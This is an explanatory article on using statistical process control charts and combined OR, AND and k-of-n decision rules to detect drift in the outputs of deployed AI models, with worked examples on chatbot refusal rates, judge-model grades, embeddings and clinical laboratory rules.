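# Combining decision rules to detect drift in the outputs of deployed AI models

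## Control charts and the two ways a monitor can fail

Drift detection means monitoring the outputs of a deployed AI model and raising an alarm when their distribution changes in a lasting way. The output distribution is how often the model produces each kind of output over a stated stream of inputs. A lasting change in it counts as drift whether it is sudden or gradual, and whatever its cause. For example, the vendor may have installed a new version of the model, or users may have started asking for different things. Most tools for detecting drift come from statistical process control, a branch of statistics developed in factories. The oldest is the control chart, a plot of one number over time with limits beyond which an alarm goes off. Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories introduced it in 1924.

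Suppose a company plots its customer-service chatbot's refusal rate once a day. Every evening a script draws 2,400 of the day's requests at random and counts how many the chatbot declined to answer. The rate has averaged 4.0% over the past two months. On Tuesday it is 4.7%, and someone has to decide whether to investigate.

Usually there is no cause to find. Each day's sample contains different requests, so the rate would vary even if the model and its users never changed. If the requests are independent and each has the same chance p of a refusal, the standard deviation of a rate based on n requests is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here that is √(0.04 × 0.96/2,400) = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points. On a control chart, "sigma" means this standard deviation of the charted number when nothing unusual is happening. Tuesday's figure is 1.75 sigma above the average, and chance alone produces a rate at least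 that high about one day in 25.

### Chance causes and assignable causes

Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, invited his readers to write the letter a over and over and try to make every copy the same. Nobody can, because the paper is rough, the pencil lead is uneven, and there are many other small influences that nobody could list. Yet one person's a's stay within a certain range and remain distinguishable from another person's. Shewhart called the small influences chance causes. He used the term assignable cause for a further cause that is not part of this steady background and that an investigator can find and remove. (Later writers say "common cause" and "special cause".) A process is in control when the monitored number varies only as it did before, so that past experience can be used to predict, "at least within limits", what comes next.

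The textbook chapter *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* illustrates the difference with an eleven-year-old who logged when his school bus arrived on 26 mornings. The average arrival time was about 8:19, and the chart's limits were about 8:10 and 8:27. On two mornings the bus arrived outside these limits. The boy had noted a broken door opener on one and a new driver on the other, which explained both arrivals. Ordinary causes such as traffic were enough to explain the variation on the other mornings.

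The division extends fairly easily to AI models. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) apply it to a hypothetical hospital model that forecasts blood pressure. Its forecasts will always be slightly off because blood pressure varies. But if the hospital adopts new guidelines for treating low blood pressure, the link between a patient's medication history and later readings changes, and the errors grow for an identifiable reason.

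### Drawing the limits

A Shewhart chart has a centre line at the in-control mean and a limit on each side, conventionally three sigma away. For the chatbot, the centre line is 4.0% and the limits are 2.8% and 5.2%. A point outside the limits sets off an alarm. This is the three-sigma rule, the only rule in the original chart. Tuesday's 4.7% is inside the limits, so nobody needs to investigate.

One of Shewhart's examples looks much like a refusal-rate chart. It shows the monthly percentage of defective items for two types of apparatus over a year. For type A, inspectors examined about 480 items a month, the mean was 1.09%, and the upper limit was 2.5%. May (3.01%) and October (2.80%) were above the limit, and engineers later found at least some of the causes. Type B's February figure of 3.03% was slightly higher than any of type A's, but it was within type B's limits because inspectors had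 examined only 99 items that month, and three defective items out of 99 could easily occur by chance.

No theorem sets the limits at three standard deviations. Shewhart thought any limits had to be justified by how well they worked in practice, and his main evidence came from about thirty items that the telephone system used by the million. As engineers tracked down the causes of points outside the limits, the average share of defectives fell from 1.4% in 1923–24 to 0.8% in 1926. He conceded that this evidence was one-sided. It suggests that points outside the limits tend to have findable causes, but it leaves open whether points inside do too. He had only a couple of cases that addressed the second question. In one, engineers removed several causes of variation from an insulating material. Every point then fell inside the limits, and a considerable further search found no other causes.

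Analysts estimate the mean and sigma from baseline data collected before monitoring starts. Statisticians call the work on the baseline Phase I and the monitoring that follows Phase II. In Phase I, an analyst computes provisional limits, investigates every point outside them, drops the points whose cause will not recur, and recomputes the limits, repeating the process if necessary. *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* calls for at least 25 samples and works through an example with exactly 25 from an electrical coil factory. Three of the unusual samples had explanations (a poor supplier, an overheated oven, the wrong die). A fourth had none, but it was discarded anyway and more data were collected. Discarding it is debatable, because removing unexplained points makes the baseline look less variable than the process really is, which makes the limits too narrow.

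Too short a baseline causes similar problems. In 1931, Shewhart estimated that limits based on only two samples of four items might give a false indication five times in 100, compared with three times in 1,000 with plenty of data. In *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control* (1939), he wrote that he had never seen a judgment of "in control" based on a small sample alone hold up against later evidence, and he wanted at least 25 samples of four before anyone made that judgment. On a daily chart, collecting 25 points takes most of a month, and the model has to stay the same throughout.

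### False alarms

A false alarm is one that goes off while the process is in control. Suppose the charted number follows a normal distribution and the points are independent. Each point then has a probability of 0.00135 of falling more than three standard deviations above the mean, and the same probability of falling that far below it, so its false-alarm probability is 0.0027. NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, part of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, describes a risk of about this size as customary but "purely arbitrary", since it depends on how many needless searches management will tolerate.

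The average run length (ARL) is the mean number of points until an alarm. If each point sets off an alarm with probability p, the wait is one point plus, with probability 1 − p, a fresh wait of the same average length. So ARL = 1 + (1 − p) × ARL, which gives ARL = 1/p. For a chart in control, p is 0.0027, so the ARL is about 370 points.

On a daily chart, 370 points span a year and a few days, which most teams could easily tolerate. On an hourly chart they span 15 days, or about 24 false alarms a year, assuming 2,400 requests in every hourly sample. If the company instead spread its daily sample over 24 hours, each point would rest on 100 requests, sigma would be nearly five times as large, and the distribution of refusal counts would be too skewed for the normal-distribution figure to hold. The exact binomial calculation gives each of these points about a 0.7% chance of passing the upper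 limit, which means a false alarm roughly every six days. NIST warns of the same problem with skewed data in general.

A team with 100 daily charts, such as one for each combination of product and language, should expect 0.27 false alarms a day, or one every 3.7 days. If the charts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on any given day is 1 − 0.9973^100, or about 24%. Over a year, the false alarms add up to about 99. If ten real changes also occur that year and each sets off one alarm, only about one alarm in eleven is real, even though every chart is working as designed.

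The time to the first false alarm also varies widely around the average. While the model is behaving as expected, about 8% of daily charts will give a false alarm within their first 30 days, half will give one by about day 257, and one in seven will run for two years without any. Partly for this reason, some statisticians prefer to state the risk over a fixed period. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) defines the false-alarm rate as the probability of an alarm within a given time span while the model still behaves as expected. For the daily refusal chart, that probability is about 22% over 90 days.

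### Missed detections and delay

The opposite failure is a missed detection, a real change that sets off no alarm. For a single point, this means the process has changed but the point still falls inside the limits. If that happens with probability β, the ARL after the change is 1/(1 − β), as *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC* explains. But a lasting shift can be detected on any later day, so given unlimited time the chart would miss almost nothing. A missed detection therefore has to mean a real change that raises no alarm *within the time that matters*, and for lasting changes the harm comes from the delay.

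A rise in the refusal rate from 4.0% to 4.4% is a shift of one sigma. The upper limit is then two sigma above the new mean, and each point has a 0.0228 probability of crossing it. The ARL is about 44 days; *Shewhart ARL*, from the documentation for the SigmaXL statistics add-in, gives 43.89. These figures hold sigma fixed, but the sigma of a proportion grows a little as the proportion rises, which would shorten the wait to about 36 days here. With sigma fixed, the chance of an alarm is 15% within a week and 50% within a month, so whether the chart has "missed" the shift depends on which period matters to the company. A rise to 5.2%, a shift of three sigma, puts the new mean exactly on the upper limit. Half of all points then fall above the limit, the ARL is 2 days, and the chance of an alarm within a week is 99%.

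Smaller shifts are very hard to detect. The software maker JMP lists an ARL of 155 points after a shift of half a sigma and 281 after a quarter of a sigma, compared with 370 for a process that has not changed.

A small shift can do more harm than a large one if it takes longer to detect. If the chatbot handles a million requests a day, the rise to 4.4% means 4,000 extra refusals a day and, on average, about 176,000 before the alarm. The rise to 5.2% means 12,000 a day but only 24,000 before the alarm. Feng and colleagues describe a view of monitoring consistent with this, in which the aim is to minimise exposure to a faulty model, so fast detection matters most where errors are serious.

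A fault that ends by itself can be detected only while it lasts. If the refusal rate jumps by three sigma for one day and then recovers, the chart misses the jump half the time. It misses a one-day jump of one sigma 98% of the time. Daily averaging makes shorter faults even harder to detect. If a botched update triples the rate to 12% for three hours, the daily average rises only to 5.0%, and the chance of an alarm is about one in three. Brief and sustained faults therefore call for different tools. In their hospital paper, Feng and colleagues recommend Shewhart charts for isolated errors and methods that analyse a whole stream of observations for sustained ones.

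Moving the limits trades one kind of failure for the other. The average run lengths below, in points, follow from the normal distribution:

| Limits at | In control | After a one-sigma shift | After a three-sigma shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sigma | 22 | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 sigma | 370 | 44 | 2.0 |
| 3.5 sigma | 2,149 | 161 | 3.2 |

SPC for Excel's *Three Sigma Limits and Control Charts* reports advice to use 3.5-sigma limits when a chart has 100 points, to keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%. Limits this wide would also reduce false alarms for the team with 100 charts, but a one-sigma shift would then take more than five months to detect on average. If the company instead keeps three-sigma limits and samples 9,600 requests a day rather than 2,400, sigma halves, the rise to 4.4% becomes a two-sigma shift, and the average wait falls to about six days while the in-control ARL stays at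 370. Classifying the extra answers would add to the cost of monitoring.

### In control does not mean good

Control limits are based on what the process did during the baseline period, not on what anyone wants it to do. Half of the chatbot's refusals may be to harmless questions, but if that was also true in the baseline, the chart will stay in control for as long as the model keeps making those mistakes. Likewise, a model that gave dangerous advice throughout the baseline can continue to do so without setting off an alarm. An improvement can also set one off, for example if a vendor fixes the needless refusals and the refusal rate drops to 2%. An alarm is evidence of change, but somebody needs to read the outputs to judge whether the change is for the worse.

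These run lengths all describe one rule on one chart, but most monitors use more than that. A team may check several numbers at once, or add rules about runs of successive points. It can combine the conditions with OR, so that any one of them sets off an alarm, or with AND, so that all must hold, and it has to work out how each choice affects false alarms and delay. It also needs a stable baseline. Shewhart warned in 1939 that the exact error probabilities belong to a mathematical model of random samples, and that in practice the randomness is itself a hypothesis that needs testing. For a deployed AI model, the team has to test whether the output distribution, when nobody changes the model, stays the same long enough for limits set last month to still be useful today.

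## Turning model outputs into a number that can be charted

The company could chart many numbers besides the refusal rate, so it has to choose which feature of the chatbot's text to measure and on which requests. This choice matters because no alarm rule can detect a change that doesn't affect the charted number.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, gives a general formulation in which each completed interaction t consists of a prompt with its context (P_t), the model's response (R_t) and any feedback from the user or a software tool (U_t). Earlier interactions can influence later prompts, as when a user rephrases a question after a poor answer, so Xie treats the interactions as statistically dependent. The response follows a probability distribution Q_t that depends on the prompt and the history. Q_t describes the whole deployed system, including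 the model, the settings for choosing its words and any search tool that supplies it with documents.

A scoring function then reduces each interaction to a number, Z_t. The alarm goes off at the first t for which some statistic computed from Z_1, …, Z_t exceeds a threshold b, which the analyst sets to control false alarms under the reference conditions. On a Shewhart chart, the statistic is the latest point's distance from the centre line in sigmas, and b is 3. Xie's article is a discussion piece and doesn't test a monitor, but it usefully lists what can change Z_t: the prompts, the model, the search system, the tools, the users' feedback and the policy on refusals.

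### Why not chart accuracy?

Monitoring accuracy, the obvious choice, requires true labels, which often arrive late or never. If a hospital model predicts 30-day survival, each point on an accuracy chart is at least a month old. Feng and colleagues, in their 2022 hospital paper, suggest also scoring such a model on an earlier outcome, such as 5-day survival, as an early warning. Free text may have no true label at all. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) note in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* that no single correct paragraph exists to compare a medical answer with, so clinicians have to read each one. One vendor's system drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week.

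Even when labels arrive, they can mislead, because people act on predictions. Suppose a model predicts that a patient's blood pressure is about to fall, and the staff give fluids. If the pressure then stays up, either the model was wrong or the treatment worked, and the record alone doesn't show which. The model will therefore appear to perform worse as it improves and the staff trust it more.

Feng and colleagues work through a similar case in their 2023 paper on feedback loops, using a model that predicts unplanned readmissions to hospital. For example, the model might flag 100 patients, of whom 60 would return within 30 days if nobody intervened. If clinicians book follow-up appointments for all 100 and prevent half of these readmissions, only 30 patients return. The share of flags that look correct then falls from 60% to 30%, even though the model hasn't changed. In the paper's simulations,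 a monitor that ignored this effect was the fastest to raise an alarm when the model deteriorated for all patients, partly because its measure had already dropped when the hospital started using the model. In other scenarios it was among the slowest. Assigning follow-up at random with known probabilities removes the bias, but some patients then miss the recommended care. Statistical adjustment avoids this problem but relies on assumptions that nobody can fully check.

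The main reason to chart outputs is that they are available immediately, but they are only a rough guide to accuracy. In a made-up example, a model reads 1,000 scans a day, and the team charts the share it marks positive.

| | Scans with disease | Correct positives | False positives | Positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 | 90 | 90 | 18% | 90% |
| Disease becomes more common | 200 | 180 | 80 | 26% | 90% |
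| Model deteriorates | 100 | 50 | 130 | 18% | 82% |

Sigma is about 1.2 percentage points here. When the disease becomes more common, the positive rate rises by more than six sigma and the chart almost certainly raises an alarm on the first day, although the model is as accurate as before. When the model deteriorates and misses half of the diseased patients instead of a tenth, the chart stays in control.

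### Live traffic and probe prompts

An output chart based on live traffic reflects both what users ask and how the model responds. Suppose 95% of the chatbot's requests are routine and it refuses 2% of them, while 5% are sensitive and it refuses 42% of those. The overall rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 42% = 4.0%. If the sensitive share grows to 8%, the rate rises to 5.2%, a shift of three sigma, even though the model has not changed. If instead the vendor makes the model stricter, so that it refuses 66% of sensitive requests, the rate also rises to 5.2% and the chart looks the same.

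A team can separate changes in the model from changes in its inputs by using probe prompts, which are fixed inputs that it sends to the model repeatedly. Fixed inputs also remove one source of noise. If a set of 100 probes contains 4 that the model always refuses and 96 that it always answers, the refusal rate is exactly 4% every day, and even one unexpected refusal or answer shows that something has happened. Real models usually generate text partly at random, so some answers vary anyway, and the team has to repeat each probe to measure how much.

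The drawback of probes is that they cover few situations. If an update changes the model's behaviour on 1% of the kinds of request that users make, the chance that 50 randomly chosen probes include none of the affected kinds is 0.99^50, or about 61%. With 200 probes it is still 13%. Sending the same 100 probes 24 times a day produces as many answers as the company's daily sample of 2,400, but they cover only 100 situations. Most probes are also single questions, so they can miss behaviour that depends on a long exchange, which Xie's formulation allows for. Finally, a probe tests only the parts of the system it passes through, so one sent straight to the vendor's model will miss a fault in the company's own document search.

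It makes sense to run both. If the live refusal rate rises while the probe results don't change, a change in users is the more likely explanation, though a change in the model that the probes don't cover would produce the same pattern.

### Proportions, averages and histograms

A proportion, such as the share of refusals or positive findings, is the simplest statistic and is easy to understand. But it doesn't show a change in which cases are counted if the total stays the same. With 96 refusals a day, the chatbot could start answering 40 dangerous requests and refusing 40 harmless ones, and the chart would not change. The proportion also depends on the program used to identify refusals. If the model starts declining in words that the program doesn't recognise, the measured rate falls while the real one stays the same.

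A team might chart an average, such as the mean risk score or the mean length of an answer. Because an average uses more of the information in each output, it can show that a model is becoming slightly more cautious well before many decisions change. But an average hides changes that cancel out. If a model that used to give every patient a risk of 0.5 starts giving half of them 0.2 and the other half 0.8, the mean remains 0.5. A second chart for the spread of the scores would show the change.

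Averaging also makes local faults harder to detect. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a mild loss of quality confined to one topic. A monitor that ran a separate test for each topic detected the loss, but one that pooled all topics never did, even when an expensive grading model scored 30% of the items. Running more tests increases the chance of a false alarm, so Li had to raise the threshold for each test.

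A histogram keeps the shape of the distribution. The team sorts the outputs into bins, compares each day's shares with the baseline shares, and charts the distance between them. One common choice, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the shares of short, medium and long answers change from 25%, 50% and 25% to 40%, 20% and 40%, the average length may not move, but the distance is ½(15 + 30 + 15) = 30 percentage points. The distance does not show which way the outputs moved, and it does not reflect changes within a bin.

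Finer bins may solve that last problem, but they add noise. Because a distance can't be negative, random differences across bins add up instead of cancelling. With 2,400 answers and no real change, the expected distance is about 1.1 percentage points for these three bins and about 8 for 100 equally common bins. The centre line therefore has to come from in-control data, and it is valid only while the number of answers per point stays roughly constant.

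### Distances between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes to represent a text or an image, usually so that similar items get similar lists. A chart of embedding distances can detect changes that nobody thought to define a category for, such as a chatbot drifting into a different style or subject. However, embedding distance is a poor measure of how important a change is. Two answers that differ only in whether they recommend 5 mg or 50 mg of a drug may have nearly identical embeddings.

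Malinovskaya, Mozharovskyi and Otto (2023), in *Statistical process monitoring of artificial neural networks*, charted the embeddings inside an image classifier. They trained a network to sort photographs into ten classes, such as ships and frogs, with 90.4% accuracy on test images. The layer they monitored represents each image by 16 numbers. For each class, they stored a reference set of training images that the network had classified correctly and most confidently. When a new image arrived, they measured how central its embedding was among those of the reference images for its predicted class. They raised an alarm if it ranked in the outermost 5%, so the false-alarm rate should have been 5%.

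They then ran the chart on 10,000 ordinary test images and on 400 images from four classes the network had never seen: kangaroos, butterflies, trains and rockets. They also tried two methods of charting the network's final output, its scores for the ten classes. The table compares one of these with their preferred embedding method.

| Reference images per class | Embeddings: alarms on ordinary images | Embeddings: alarms on new classes | Output scores: alarms on ordinary images | Output scores: alarms on new classes |
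|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 47% | 91% | 57% | 92% |
| 3,000 | 39% | 86% | 44% | 87% |
| 4,000 | 31% | 79% | 33% | 79% |

The chart found most of the new images, but a rule designed to give one false alarm in 20 images gave one in about three, even with the largest reference set. This is partly because the chart also reacts to the classifier's mistakes. With 4,000 reference images, it flagged about 84% of the misclassified test images and 26% of the correctly classified ones. Because far more images were classified correctly, roughly three-quarters of the alarms on ordinary images were for images the network had got right. Another likely reason is that the most confidently classified training images vary less than ordinary images, which makes the limits too tight. The advantage over output scores fell from ten percentage points with the smallest reference set to two with the largest.

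A team could avoid much of this trouble by charting the daily share of flagged images, with 31% as the centre line. If a tenth of 1,000 daily images came from unknown classes, the share would rise to about 36%, a shift of slightly more than three sigma. The experiment did not test model updates, since the network stayed fixed and only the images changed. A new network would produce embeddings on a different scale, and the old reference set would be useless. To monitor a chatbot that its vendor may update, the team would need a separate embedding model that it keeps frozen and applies to the chatbot's answers.

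Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and two universities have used similar distances on the inputs to medical models. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) tried to detect images that a diagnostic model was not meant to receive, such as a knee X-ray sent to a chest X-ray model. They trained networks to extract features from suitable images and measured how far each new image was from the average. A three-sigma rule then caught 98.0% of the unsuitable CT images, 98.4% of the images that were not chest X-rays, and 85.4% of children's chest X-rays in a stream meant for adults.

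To detect a gradual change in the stream, they averaged the distances for each day and used a CUSUM chart, which keeps a running sum of deviations from the expected value. An earlier version of the work, *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, 2024), simulated a hospital that receives 100 chest X-rays a day. When the share of unsuitable images rose from 0–1% to 3–5%, the chart raised an alarm within two days. The choice of features mattered a great deal. Simple statistics such as an image's average brightness couldn't separate chest X-rays from other kinds.

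These are good results for input monitoring, and they are sometimes relevant to outputs, because strange inputs tend to produce unreliable outputs. But the charts contain no information about the diagnostic model. If the vendor replaced the model overnight, similar X-rays would arrive the next morning and the charts would stay in control. Zamzmi and colleagues say the same framework could monitor outputs, but they tested it only on inputs.

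### Token probabilities

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a probability for every possible next token. Tracking the logarithms of these probabilities on fixed prompts can reveal a change in the model before any answer changes. If the most likely token's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.70, a system that always picks the most likely token will still write the same one, but the chart will move. The drawback is that the chart also reacts to changes no user would notice. The probabilities are also weak evidence that an answer is true, and Xie warns that a response can appear confident while being poorly calibrated for factual correctness. The team can use this method only if the vendor releases the probabilities.

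### Grades from a second model

Statistics on refusals, lengths and topics don't measure whether an answer is good, so many teams ask a second language model, known as a judge, to grade the first model's answers against written criteria. A chart of the average grade can reveal a loss of quality that leaves the other statistics unchanged.

A judge's score can't reveal faults that the judge overlooks. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of an AI system that writes up a doctor's visit and leaves out the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the judge's criteria don't mention follow-up advice, the note may pass. Adding that criterion may not be enough. In one experiment they cite, judges of eight different designs detected added or altered facts well, but were little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. In another evaluation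 of a system that supports decisions about children's care, judges passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

The judge is also a model, and it can drift. A vendor may update it without notice, or a colleague may reword its instructions. In an audit of three commercial note-writing systems, also cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, treat a judge as a measuring instrument whose accuracy and biases need checking for each version. Their panel of eight judges includes four successive releases from one developer.

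Even a small change in the judge can look like a change in the product. Li switched the judge from one version of Google's Gemini to another and found that grades, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.03 to 0.07 relative to human labels. If individual grades have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the team averages 400 a day, sigma for the daily average is 0.0125, so a rise of 0.05 is four sigma. The chart would probably raise an alarm on the first day, even though the quality of the chatbot's answers had not changed.

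Li's solution applies the idea of probe prompts to the judge. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside some human-graded answers, called anchors. The current judge regrades one anchor at regular intervals, and a separate test tracks the gap between its grades and the human ones. Since the anchors never change, only a change in the judge can move that gap. The test works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that the judge is unchanged. If the judge is unchanged, the probability that a stake of 1 ever grows to 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring continues.

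The method attributes a change to the judge if the anchor test raises an alarm before the main monitor does, or within a set number of items afterwards. If only the main monitor raises an alarm, the method attributes the change to the product. It allows for a late anchor alarm because a new judge also affects the main monitor and may trigger it first. The method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs with the new version of Gemini. When Li instead gave the judge stricter instructions, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset. A standard significance test, repeated on a rolling window each time a new anchor grade arrived, gave false alarms on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

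If both tests raise alarms close together, the method always attributes them to the judge, so it could miss a real product fault that coincides with a judge update. Anchors also go out of date. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that fixed cases can't show whether a judge is still reliable on a hospital's current patients, and they recommend that clinicians also review a sample of fresh cases.

### What practitioners use

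*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, 37 of them academic and the rest mostly tool websites and preprints. The most commonly monitored properties were operational ones such as speed and cost, followed by changes in inputs, safety, and changes in predictions. To detect problems, the sources most often described fixed thresholds, distances between distributions, rule-based checks and grades from a language model. Comparisons of embeddings were much less common. Teams with conventional predictive models mostly compared distributions, while those with generative models relied more on language-model grades, usually alongside thresholds on numbers such as response time.

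The review describes well what tools offer but provides much less evidence that they work. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 reported only offline or controlled tests, and the other nine evaluated monitoring in live use. The gap was widest for generative AI, where most of the evidence came from vendors' own claims.

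## OR and AND rules for checks made at the same time

Suppose the company runs three checks on the chatbot every evening: refusal rate, average answer length and average grade from a judge. A check raises a flag when its number passes a limit in the worrying direction (more refusals, shorter answers or lower grades). An OR rule triggers an alarm if there is at least one flag, while an AND rule requires all three on the same evening. A k-of-n rule requires at least k flags from n checks, so a two-of-three rule is stricter than OR but less strict than AND.

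### False alarms and misses

Let a be the probability that a check produces a flag while the process is in control, and d the probability that it produces one when there is a fault. Assume for now that all m checks are independent and have the same a and d. An OR rule raises an alarm if at least one check produces a flag. In control, the probability that none does is (1 − a)^m, so the false-alarm probability is 1 − (1 − a)^m. The same reasoning gives a detection probability of 1 − (1 − d)^m. An AND rule raises an alarm only if every check produces a flag, so its false-alarm probability is a^m and its detection probability is d^m.

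For a k-of-n rule, the number of flags follows a binomial distribution. In control, the probability of exactly j flags is C(n, j) × a^j × (1 − a)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j checks from n. The false-alarm probability is the sum of these terms from j = k to j = n. Replacing a with d in that sum gives the detection probability.

For three checks with a = 0.05 and d = 0.6, the two-of-three rule has a false-alarm probability of 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725. The other figures follow in the same way.

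| Rule | False alarms | Average time between false alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 5% | 20 days | 40% |
| OR | 14.3% | 7 days | 6.4% |
| Two-of-three | 0.7% | 138 days | 35.2% |
| AND | 0.0125% | 22 years | 78.4% |

The two-of-three rule detects more faults than a single check and gives fewer false alarms. It detects more only because each check detects the fault more than half the time. If d were 0.4, the rule would detect 35% of faults, compared with 40% for a single check.

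### Comparing rules at the same false-alarm rate

The table's comparison of OR and AND is unfair because the OR rule, which looks more sensitive, also has more than a thousand times as many false alarms. A fair comparison of detection requires first adjusting the limits so that every rule has the same false-alarm probability.

To find how each check's detection probability d changes with its false-flag rate a, suppose each number follows a normal distribution. A false-flag rate of 5% then puts the limit 1.64 sigma from the mean, and a detection probability of 0.6 means that the fault moves the number by 1.9 sigma. If the company allows a total false-alarm chance of 5% each evening, the OR rule requires 1 − (1 − a)³ = 0.05, so a falls to 0.017 and each limit moves out to 2.12 sigma. The AND rule requires a³ = 0.05, so a rises to 0.37 and each limit moves in to 0.34 sigma.

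| Rule, with 5% false alarms | Limit | Detection if all three move 1.9 sigma | Detection if one moves 1.9 sigma | Detection if one moves 4 sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 2.12 sigma | 80% | 43% | 97% |
| Two-of-three | 1.10 sigma | 88% | 20% | 25% |
| AND | 0.34 sigma | 83% | 13% | 14% |
| Average of the three | 1.64 sigma | 95% | 29% | 75% |

When a fault moves all three numbers, the order reverses and OR misses the most faults. The gap widens if the company wants fewer false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 0.135%, the rate for one side of a three-sigma chart, OR detects 22% of these faults and the other two voting rules detect about 42% each.

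OR is much better for a fault that shows up in only one number. Suppose a vendor's update makes the chatbot refuse more often but leaves answer lengths and grades as they were. However large the rise in refusals, the AND rule can raise an alarm only on days when the other two checks both flag by chance, which is 0.37² = 14% of days.

The rule in the last row of the table averages the three numbers, each measured in sigmas, and applies one limit to the result instead of flagging each number separately. This works better than voting when all three move together, because a flag doesn't record how far a number is from its limit. It works worse than OR when a fault affects only one number. The choice of rule therefore depends on which faults the team expects, and a team that expects both kinds might run an average alongside individual checks with wide limits.

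### Correlated checks

If the three checks were copies of one measurement, they would always agree. Combining them would gain the company nothing, because every rule would have the same 5% false alarm rate and 60% detection rate as a single check.

Most sets of checks are partly correlated. The company computes all three of its numbers from the same 2,400 answers, and refusals tend to be short, so a day with many refusals will probably also have a low average length. This correlation raises the false-alarm probability most under the AND rule. Suppose each check has a 5% false-flag rate, but on 2% of days something harmless, such as a burst of odd requests after a news story, sets off all three, and on the other days the checks are independent. The OR rule's false-alarm probability falls from 14.3% to 10.7%. The AND rule's rises from 0.0125% to 2.0%, so its false alarms come about every 50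 days instead of every 22 years. The two-of-three rule's rises from 0.7% to 2.3%.

One remedy is a joint chart, which usually uses Hotelling's T², a measure of how far a set of results is from its usual averages, given how the results normally vary together. For two numbers x and y, measured in sigmas from their averages, with a known correlation r, T² is (x² − 2rxy + y²)/(1 − r²). An alarm limit of 11.8 gives the same 0.27% false-alarm rate as a three-sigma chart. If r is 0.7 and both numbers are two sigma high, T² is only 4.7, because the numbers usually rise together. If one is two sigma high and the other two sigma low, T² is 26.7 and the chart raises an alarm, although both numbers are within three-sigma limits. The drawback is that a real fault that raises both numbers looks much like ordinary variation.

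Ialongo (2025), in *Use of Hoteling's T2 multivariate control chart for effective monitoring*, compared a joint chart with separate charts on a hospital test for an epilepsy drug. The laboratory measured samples at three known concentrations in each batch, and the correlations between the results ranged from about 0.6 to 0.8. Ialongo used 59 batches to learn the normal pattern and monitored 25 more. The joint chart raised no alarms, while the separate charts for the three concentrations raised 12. Correlation can't explain all of these, because it changes how flags cluster but not how many each chart produces on average. Even with two-sigma limits, three charts in control would average only three or four flags in total over 25 batches. Either the test had shifted or the separate limits didn't suit it, so the comparison doesn't show which method was right.

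### The Westgard procedure

Clinical laboratories have combined AND and OR rules since 1981, when James Westgard and colleagues published a set of rules for deciding whether an analyser is working properly. *Internal quality control* (Westgard, 2003) describes how laboratories plot their analysers' results for control samples, which are materials of known value, on control charts. Each decision covers a run, which is a period or a group of patient samples. If the controls fail, the laboratory rejects the run and looks for the problem.

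In the 1950s, laboratories set the limits at two sigma, and a single control falls outside them by chance about 4.6% of the time. US rules require at least two controls per run, and laboratories rejected the run if either was outside. This is an OR rule, and its false-alarm probability for two controls is 1 − 0.954², or about 9%. *"Westgard Rules" and Multirules* gives false-rejection rates of 9%, 14% and 18% for two, three and four controls, though the formula gives 13% and 17% for the last two. Limits at three sigma keep the rate to about 1% but miss more of the errors that matter to patients.

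Westgard's solution uses six rules. In their names, the first number is a count of control results and the subscript is a limit, so 1_2s means one result that is more than two standard deviations from the mean.

| Rule | Condition | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1_2s | One result beyond two sigma | Warning |
| 1_3s | One result beyond three sigma | Rejection, mainly for random error |
| R_4s | Within a run, one result above +2 sigma and another below −2 sigma | Rejection, mainly for random error |
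| 2_2s | Two successive results beyond two sigma on the same side | Rejection, for systematic error |
| 4_1s | Four successive results beyond one sigma on the same side | Rejection, for systematic error |
| 10_x | Ten successive results on the same side of the mean | Rejection, for systematic error |

Random error makes results more scattered, and systematic error shifts them all in one direction. Three of the rules use successive results, as the older Western Electric rules for factories do.

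The laboratory rejects a run if the warning rule holds AND at least one rejection rule holds. Westgard compares the warning step to following up a positive screening test with a more specific one, which reduces false positives. The set of rejection rules is like ordering two liver tests and acting if either is abnormal, which reduces misses.

The 1_3s, 2_2s and R_4s rules all require at least one result beyond two sigma, which is enough to trigger the 1_2s warning rule. Combining any of them with the warning rule by AND therefore has no effect. False rejections fall because the laboratory no longer rejects on 1_2s alone. The exact figures below are for a run of two controls, leave out the two longer rules, and assume that a fault moves both controls by three sigma.

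| Rule | False rejections | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1_2s | 8.9% | 97% |
| 1_3s | 0.5% | 75% |
| 1_3s OR 2_2s OR R_4s | 0.7% | 87% |

A single limit at 2.91 sigma would also give 0.7% false rejections but would detect only 78% of these faults, so the combination works better than a single limit when the two controls move together.

### Criticism of the warning step

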